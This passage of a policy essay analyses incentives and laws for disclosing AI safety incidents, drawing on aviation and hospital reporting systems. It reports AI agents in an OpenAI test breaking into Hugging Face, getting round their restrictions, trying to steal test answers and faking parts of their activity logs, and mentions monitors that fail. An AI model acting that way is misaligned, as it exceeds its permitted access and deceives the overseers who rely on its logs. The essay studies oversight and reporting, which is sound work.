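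The model also leaves out people like Hugging Face's staff and users, who had no say in OpenAI's tests, and it ignores that developers partly share a reputation. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026). This shared risk gives developers a reason to warn each other, though nobody seems to have measured how strong that reason is.

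Finally, firms in Swank and Visser's model have only one kind of ability, whereas an AI incident can lower a developer's reputation for controlling its models and raise its reputation for building powerful ones. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as an unprecedented incident that involved state-of-the-art cyber capabilities. That description could worry customers who want a safe product but appeal to those who want the most capable one.

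### When candour pays

A developer that reports its own failure also shows that it was able to find it. The running example can include this. Suppose able firms find 80% of their failures and less able firms find 40%. Among 100 firms, the results are:

| | Able firms | Less able firms | Reputation if outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a failure and found it | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Had a failure and missed it | 2 | 18 | 0.10 |
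| Had no failure | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |

If firms report the failures they find, reporting one leaves a firm at 0.40, whereas a firm whose failure comes out some other way falls to 0.10. A firm without a failure looks the same as one with an undiscovered failure. Let d be the chance that outsiders discover a failure the firm has not reported. A firm that has found one is indifferent between reporting it and hiding it when

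0.40 = (1 − d) × [40 + 2(1 − d)] / [60 + 20(1 − d)] + d × 0.10

The fraction is the reputation of a silent firm whose failure nobody has discovered. The solution is d ≈ 0.36, so the firm does better by reporting if it thinks outsiders have more than about a 36% chance of discovering the failure. Discovery was close to certain for OpenAI once it knew Hugging Face had found the name of its server. It was probably much less likely for Anthropic in July, since its victims had not noticed anything.

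Reporting a failure can raise a firm's reputation above its starting point if less able firms rarely find their own failures. If those firms found only 20% of them, reporting one would raise a firm's reputation from 0.50 to 0.57.

Developers seem to understand that outsiders give credit for detecting problems. Anthropic listed its "proactive review" first among its differences from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that its own security team had discovered the activity, though the alert behind this discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

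Anthropic presents itself as a company that puts safety first, so it has more to gain from a reputation for candour and more to lose if someone catches it hiding an incident. In its draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to buyers of its shares, it said it believed the market would reward reliable, trustworthy and secure systems. Any developer would like customers to believe this, but Wang and Soni report that Anthropic also called the returns on its safety investments unclear, an admission that it cannot yet show the belief to be true.

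A developer can also disclose selectively. OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate how its agents had behaved, and the two organisations published a 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to cover 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gave the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had responded, which are the questions that bear most directly on its competence.

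However, OpenAI itself published much of the unflattering chronology of the Hugging Face breach. Axios based *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) on the company's technical report. A company concerned only with its reputation would be unlikely to volunteer those dates unless it expected them to come out anyway. By then, California's attorney general had announced an investigation, and members of Congress had demanded records.

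### OpenAI's targets of six and twelve business days

OpenAI announced its disclosure policy on 16 September, together with the six incidents. As Fried and Sabin describe it, any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation will take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it reserves the right to delay details for security or legal reasons.

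A promise like this is easiest to make before the firm knows what it will have to report. It also helps outsiders interpret silence. If a possible incident becomes known and OpenAI has said nothing about it after twelve business days, the company must have judged that the case needs a large investigation, decided there was nothing to disclose, or missed its target.

OpenAI's targets are weakest for the cases where it has the most to lose. The slower process will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, which would have included the Hugging Face break-in and might have included the German wiki and the Australian portal. The policy favours disclosure when a case's significance is uncertain, but this mainly helps with smaller cases, which a developer has less reason to hide.

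Employees can start the process but cannot publish anything themselves. If the reviewers overrule them, they can take the case to senior leaders. In the terms of Onuchic and Ramos's model, the policy lets any employee propose disclosure but does not change who can block it. To tell whether OpenAI had met its targets, outsiders would also need to know when an employee first flagged each case. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the law would be more durable.

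### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The listing gave it public investors, new legal duties and a publicly quoted share price. OpenAI had also filed for an offering, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that the offering would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

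About 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's draft prospectus covered risks, as did 93 of the 335 pages in the public version. Much of this was about what might happen. For example, Anthropic warned that it might not discover a model's unexpected capabilities until they had caused a significant safety incident.

Anthropic's IPO filing also described events that had already happened. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that it cited the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of the unintended results of AI acting autonomously. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026), it also included an operation from September 2025, in which Anthropic said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used one of its products to attack about 30 targets. Both were already public, so telling investors about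 them revealed little about Anthropic's willingness to disclose a hidden failure.

Securities law gives a company a reason to disclose break-ins by its models. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a company can break the main federal rule against misleading investors by telling a half-truth, but not by silence alone. A company would risk telling a half-truth if it described break-ins as only a possibility after several had occurred. The rule therefore puts more pressure on a company that discusses a risk than on one that does not mention it, although a prospectus must cover the main risks in any case.

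Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gave listed companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after judging it material, meaning important to investors. The rules concern harm to a company's own systems and data, so they might not cover a case in which a developer's model enters someone else's system without affecting the developer's data.

Google's case shows that such duties may achieve little for this kind of incident. Its parent company has been listed since 2004, yet the May break-ins became public only when a newspaper asked about them. Three small intrusions during a test may not be material to shareholders in a company that size, even if they matter to the victims and other developers could learn from them.

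Anthropic's share offering could have encouraged or discouraged disclosure. A company about to sell shares has a reason to reveal bad news first, because buyers who learn of it later may sue. It also has a reason to withhold bad news, to keep the price up until the sale. Anthropic made its October disclosures while preparing the offering, which is consistent with wanting to reveal bad news before the sale. But it had detected the false police tip only in late September, so the offering may not have affected the timing.

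Anthropic's share price cannot yet settle the question, because every incident in the table became public before the shares began trading. The closest event came in late November, when chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. HuffPost Greece, in *Anthropic* (2026), cited a Financial Times report that the shares had risen 8% to $99. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so the rise was not a response to bad news about safety. One day's rise also doesn't show that investors were rewarding caution.

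The shares are so volatile that a single day's price change is uninformative. According to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, they gained about 32% in one week, reaching $121.04 on 3 December. They then fell about 3% overnight after a report that OpenAI was missing its revenue target. Investors evidently compare the two companies, at least on revenue.

If Anthropic's price typically moves by 5% a day, chance alone would typically move it by about 23% over a month of 21 trading days. To detect an effect as large as the 3.6% fall that followed the discovery of withheld cyber-attacks at other firms, researchers would need roughly 150 separate incidents at Anthropic, or somewhat fewer if they first removed market-wide movements from the price.

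## Who should receive a report, and under what protection

Nobody can yet measure how much investors penalize a developer for disclosing a safety incident, but lawmakers can decide whether investors learn of it. If developer A's monitor fails, they could require A to disclose the failure publicly or report it confidentially to a regulator. A might instead tell only other developers, or publish the failure voluntarily.

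### What the market learns under each design

The running example gives rough numbers for A's incentives. In it, half of all firms hold evidence about their projects, and a full reputation is worth 100. The figures for care are based on precautions that lower the chance of failure by 10 percentage points.

| Design | Who learns of A's failure | Reputation A loses by reporting | Average reputation gained by testing | Reputational reward for care |
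|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate | Everyone | 25 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Confidential report to a regulator | The regulator and any firm it warns | 0 if nothing leaks | 10 to 25 | 1.2 |
| Sharing among developers | Member firms | 0 if nothing leaks | 10 to 25 | 1.2 |
| Voluntary publication | Everyone, if A publishes | 18 to 25 | 10 to 25 | 1.2 |

Under a public mandate, outsiders assume that a silent firm has no evidence, so A's reputation falls from 50 to 25 if it complies. If A breaks the law and hides the failure, it avoids that loss of 25 unless someone discovers the failure. Suppose outsiders discover one hidden failure in three. Hiding then saves A about 17 on average. Because A is fined only if it is caught, the fine would have to exceed 50 to persuade it to report.

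Mandatory reporting can also discourage firms from looking for failures. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describe one way this could happen. If a company has to report only what a risk assessment reveals, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly.

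Under each of the other three designs, the market mostly sees the successes that firms prove and few of the failures, so the designs give firms the same incentives to test and to take care. They differ in who else can use the information.

A regulator can warn B without naming A. Even if one in ten confidential reports leaked, A would lose only about 2 on average by reporting. But there are few leading AI developers, and their incidents are distinctive, so outsiders might identify A from the details of a report even if it doesn't name A.

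Developers who share only with each other need a reason to help a competitor. In the earlier example of a race with a dead end, a firm lost about 23 by telling its rival, which gained about 73. If both are equally likely to find the next dead end first, an agreement to tell each other is worth (73 − 23)/2 = 25 to each firm every time. Let δ be the chance that there will be another dead end to exchange after this one. A firm that would lose the agreement by hiding something does better to tell when

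25δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 23

This holds if δ is at least 0.48. The agreement works only if each firm can find out when the other has hidden something. Swank and Visser's result about global markets also applies here, so A has a reason to keep quiet about its monitor's faults if customers can see which safeguards B adopts.

### Protected reporting in aviation and medicine

In autumn 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood the instructions for landing at Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

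The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, invited confidential reports the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It still runs the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

A pilot, air-traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with a strip that carries the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts may phone for more information. They then date-stamp the strip and return it. Before they add the report to a public database, they remove names and make other details that could identify the reporter, such as exact dates, less specific.

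If the FAA learns of the same event from radar or a witness, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who produces the stamped strip. The person must have reported within 10 days of the event, or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and events that show a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

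The Aviation Safety Reporting System protects people who report near misses and leaves accidents to investigators. The designers of an AI version would have to decide whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is more like a near miss or an accident, since it hurt nobody physically but did affect an outside company.

ASRS protects individuals, whereas most AI rules put the duty to report on companies. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines and other firms. Under that programme, the FAA forgoes a fine if a firm reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it by other means, stops the violation at once and makes a fix that the FAA accepts. Anthropic's July disclosure, which followed its own review, fits those conditions better than Google's admission, which followed a question from a newspaper.

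In 2001, Denmark passed a law that required air-traffic controllers to report mishaps and made it an offence not to. In return, the law kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. This protection did not cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol. Anyone who breached the confidentiality could also be punished. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (Global Aviation Information Network, 2004), controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after it.

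There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law, and controllers may have begun to report kinds of events they had previously ignored. Still, a sixtyfold rise is hard to explain without the new protection, the new duty or both, though the figures don't show how much each contributed.

*Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (Evans and colleagues, 2007) describes a better-controlled test in Australia, which compared ten hospital units that adopted a new reporting system with ten that kept the old one. Staff in the first group received training and feedback, and could report anonymously on a one-page form or by phoning a call centre. Reports from their wards rose by about 60 per 10,000 patient-days relative to the comparison wards. Nurses made nearly all of these extra reports, so the changes did little to increase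 reporting by doctors on the wards. Anonymous reports across wards and emergency departments rose by about 20 per 10,000 patient-days and visits.

The researchers did not assign units at random, and the new system changed several things at once, so a shorter form may have mattered more than anonymity. The gain is also much smaller than Denmark's, perhaps because hospital staff already had a working system and the trial did not change their legal position.

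### Why more reports need not mean more safety

Report counts can mislead about changes over time, as they can when outsiders compare two developers. If failures fall from 40 to 30 while the share reported rises from 10% to 80%, the number of reports rises from 4 to 24.

Measuring safety requires a source that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital*, Sari and colleagues (2007) reviewed the records of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. The records and the hospital's reporting system together revealed 324 incidents, of which staff had reported 54. Incidents had harmed patients in 110 of the admissions, and the reporting system had captured only six of these.

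A report improves safety only if somebody acts on it. The Danish and Australian figures count reports but don't measure how many collisions were avoided or how many patients were spared harm. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to reading patient records is to search past test runs, as Anthropic did in July, preferably with someone from outside the company doing the search.

### What the AI laws require

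In July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws. California's is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
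|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A state agency |
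| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As under the Act |

Developers can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this about the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to report if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

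Reports under these laws go to officials, so none of the laws is a public mandate as the earlier table uses the term. California exempts these reports from its public records law, though from 2027 its emergency office must publish an annual summary without names. The EU also treats the reports as confidential. In September, a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the German wiki but declined to say when it had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Outsiders so far had no way to tell whether OpenAI had reported promptly.

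Penalties vary widely. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic raised 81,000 times California's maximum when it sold shares, so such a fine would matter little to a developer that feared for its reputation. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission does not treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

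### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

The statute shows how he could reach that view. As Arnold and Llerena explain, the three states recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused none of this. The remaining kind needs no injury, but every part of its definition must hold:

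- **Deception.** The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents got round their restrictions and tried to steal test answers, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. METR's investigation later found that some had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case.
- **Setting.** The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack software, not their honesty, so the break-in arguably meets this condition.
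- **Risk.** The incident must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest part to satisfy, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. They also object to the rule's structure. Officials often need a report to tell whether a model deceived its developer or an event shows greater danger, yet a developer need not report until those conditions hold. Even a compulsory report would contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

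These gaps matter for learning because the law mainly requires reports of disasters that everyone would hear about anyway. A's discovery that its monitor can fail would probably not have to be reported, since it came from a test and hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, including safety failures and unexpected capabilities in models not yet on sale.

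### The dispute over the EU's rules

The EU definition has a similar gap. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, a serious incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta say the Hugging Face break-in arguably did none of these. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) thinks the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

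Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers internal tests. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays a Euronews report, cites experts who think the Act does not apply and a Commission official who thinks it may apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

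OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, and by mid-October it was also looking into Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office had gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests for information that the Office issued on 29 August and the fines it can impose for incorrect or misleading answers. Hardwareluxx noted that the Office had not yet found a breach of the Act.

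A regulator's power to ask follow-up questions may matter more than the first report. A developer that chooses what to say can give the regulator the mildest truthful account, just as it can with the market. Doing so is riskier if the regulator can demand documents.

The EU rules still do not ensure that other developers learn from a reported failure. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers. LawAI adds that the Act allows the Commission to share reports with other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. If the United States signed one, it could learn from the Commission about failures at its own companies.

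### Federal steps since October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report these incidents. On 4 October, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to make recommendations.

Within a week the task force declared that developers had to report incidents and remedy any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says the task force described this as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but did not explain how it would check compliance or punish violations. For now, developers can only guess at the consequences of not reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to MeriTalk's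 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said on 17 October that the task force was considering mandatory reporting.

Three federal agencies have published voluntary guidance that covers far more than the state laws do. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the developer is harmed. It defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident, and it sets up channels for reporting both to the agencies. The flaw in A's monitor would probably count as a near miss. The agencies also ask developers to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and to find the root cause before restarting a system. Those steps would help an investigator check a developer's account later.

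In November the task force turned from threats to incentives. It urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, because existing policies might discourage companies from sharing important information. *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a report in Egypt's Shorouk News that relays Bloomberg's reporting, attributes this to an unnamed official. A request to federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from using what a developer admits.

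The Justice Department has been preparing to enforce the law. On 5 November it announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). On 3 December it issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance programme. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do. Credit for monitoring could give developers a reason to look for failures, but the prospect of prosecution could deter them from reporting what they find.

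### The FRONTIER Act

A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, could settle some of this. It would require large developers to report incidents, assess catastrophic risks and accept independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 18 November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

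The bill had not become law by early December. In mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that no AI bill approved by a House committee had reached a vote of the full House. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's original supporters, was reworking it by November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had not agreed to the changes, and she may proceed without him. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then must start again. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, though the president can veto what they pass.

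Other proposals would cover failures like A's more directly. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have developers report failures of critical safeguards as well as loss of control over agents. How well this would work depends on what counts as critical and who sees the reports.

### Sharing among developers and mixed systems

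Several leading developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, threats to those models and dangerous new capabilities. If A and B were both members, A could pass on its recorded commands without telling the market.

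Outsiders cannot see what members hold back, so they cannot judge how well the arrangement works. The theory suggests that members will readily share news of attackers, because attackers threaten all of them and the news doesn't make any member look bad. They have more reason to hold back evidence that a safeguard they designed has failed. Smaller developers outside the Forum may hear nothing, although they may have the least capacity to find such faults themselves.

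Many proposals therefore give different audiences different amounts of information. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this tiered disclosure. The public might learn that a monitor failed, other developers how it failed, and the regulator exactly which commands got through. This protects technical secrets and hides the weakness from attackers, but it does not protect A's reputation if the public notice names A.

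Hybrid reporting sets different rules for severe and less severe incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recommends compulsory disclosure of severe incidents, similar to the rules for cyber-attacks on listed companies. For other incidents, it proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, host a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on ASRS. The market would then learn of the failures most informative about safety, and developers could report a near miss without losing customers.

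Having two tiers gives a developer a reason to classify a severe incident as mild. If its reputation falls by 18 after a public report and not at all after a confidential one, it will put every doubtful case in the lower tier. Someone other than the developer therefore has to decide the difficult cases. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which would help.

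Timing can vary as well. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a full report once the developer has dealt with the problem, with periodic reports for less urgent matters. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports so that companies that look for problems do not suffer for it. They observe that a company that volunteers information currently attracts more scrutiny than one that cooperates less.

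GovAI also recommends piloting a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use a report against the company that made it, or to limit such use. This would lower the legal risk of reporting, but it wouldn't change the risk to the company's reputation unless the report also stayed confidential. A pilot could show which risk deters developers more.

### Whether confidentiality shields careless firms

Confidential reporting denies customers the chance to avoid a careless firm, which then has less reason to improve. In the running example, confidentiality lowers the firm's reputational reward for care from 2.1 to 1.2. A regulator could make up the difference by charging firms 18 for each failure they report, but a firm would then lose as much by reporting a failure as by publishing it while other firms hid theirs.

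Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose charging a firm that reports itself slightly less than the penalty it would expect, on average, if it stayed silent. Firms then report, and the cost of having done wrong barely changes. Suppose the regulator discovers one hidden failure in three. It could charge 18 for a reported failure and more than 54 for one it discovers. If it also names the firms it catches, and the damage to their reputation costs them a further 18, the fine for a discovered failure need only exceed 36.

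The charge for reported failures would make testing less attractive. In the example, 40% of tests reveal a failure, so the charge would reduce the average gain from testing by about 7. Testing would still raise a firm's expected payoff by between 3 and 18, before subtracting the cost of the test, but some firms might no longer test. Lawmakers would have to require tests, as with a public mandate, or set a lower charge and accept less care.

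ASRS's exclusions address the objection. Its protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and someone who has recently broken the rules cannot use the waiver. The FAA can also punish a violation it discovers another way if the person did not report it in time. Similar limits for AI would deny protection to a developer that knew about a flaw and carried on. It would be hard to judge whether a developer knew, since one team may see early warning signs that another does not, as happened at OpenAI.

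Under GovAI's proposals, developers would have to plan repairs, and officials would check that they had made them. A regulator that can demand repairs does not need customers to force them, but it does need enough technical staff to recognise a bad repair and enough independence to insist on a better one. If it lacks either, confidentiality hides the regulator's failures as well as the developer's.

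### When an employee reports instead

All these systems depend on someone at the company being willing to report. If managers refuse, an engineer may still want to, and legal protection makes reporting less risky.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

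These terms leave the same gap as the reporting rules. A's engineer could show that a monitor had failed, but might struggle to show that this created a catastrophic danger. Since the law does not require A to report the failure, hiding it is not a violation that the engineer could report. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, so the market may never learn about failures reported to the attorney general.

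EU rules go further on this point. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must still concern a breach of the law, so the dispute over what the Act covers matters here too.

Protection can also change what the company does before anyone speaks. In the earlier example, a developer that gains credit for finding its own failure did better to report it when it thought the chance of discovery was above about 36%. Suppose ten engineers know about the failure and each decides independently whether to reveal it. If each has about a 4% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one will speak is roughly 36%. If only two people know, each needs a 20% chance. A company that wants to hide failures therefore has a reason to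 tell fewer of its staff, which would leave the engineers who build the next monitor as poorly informed as B.
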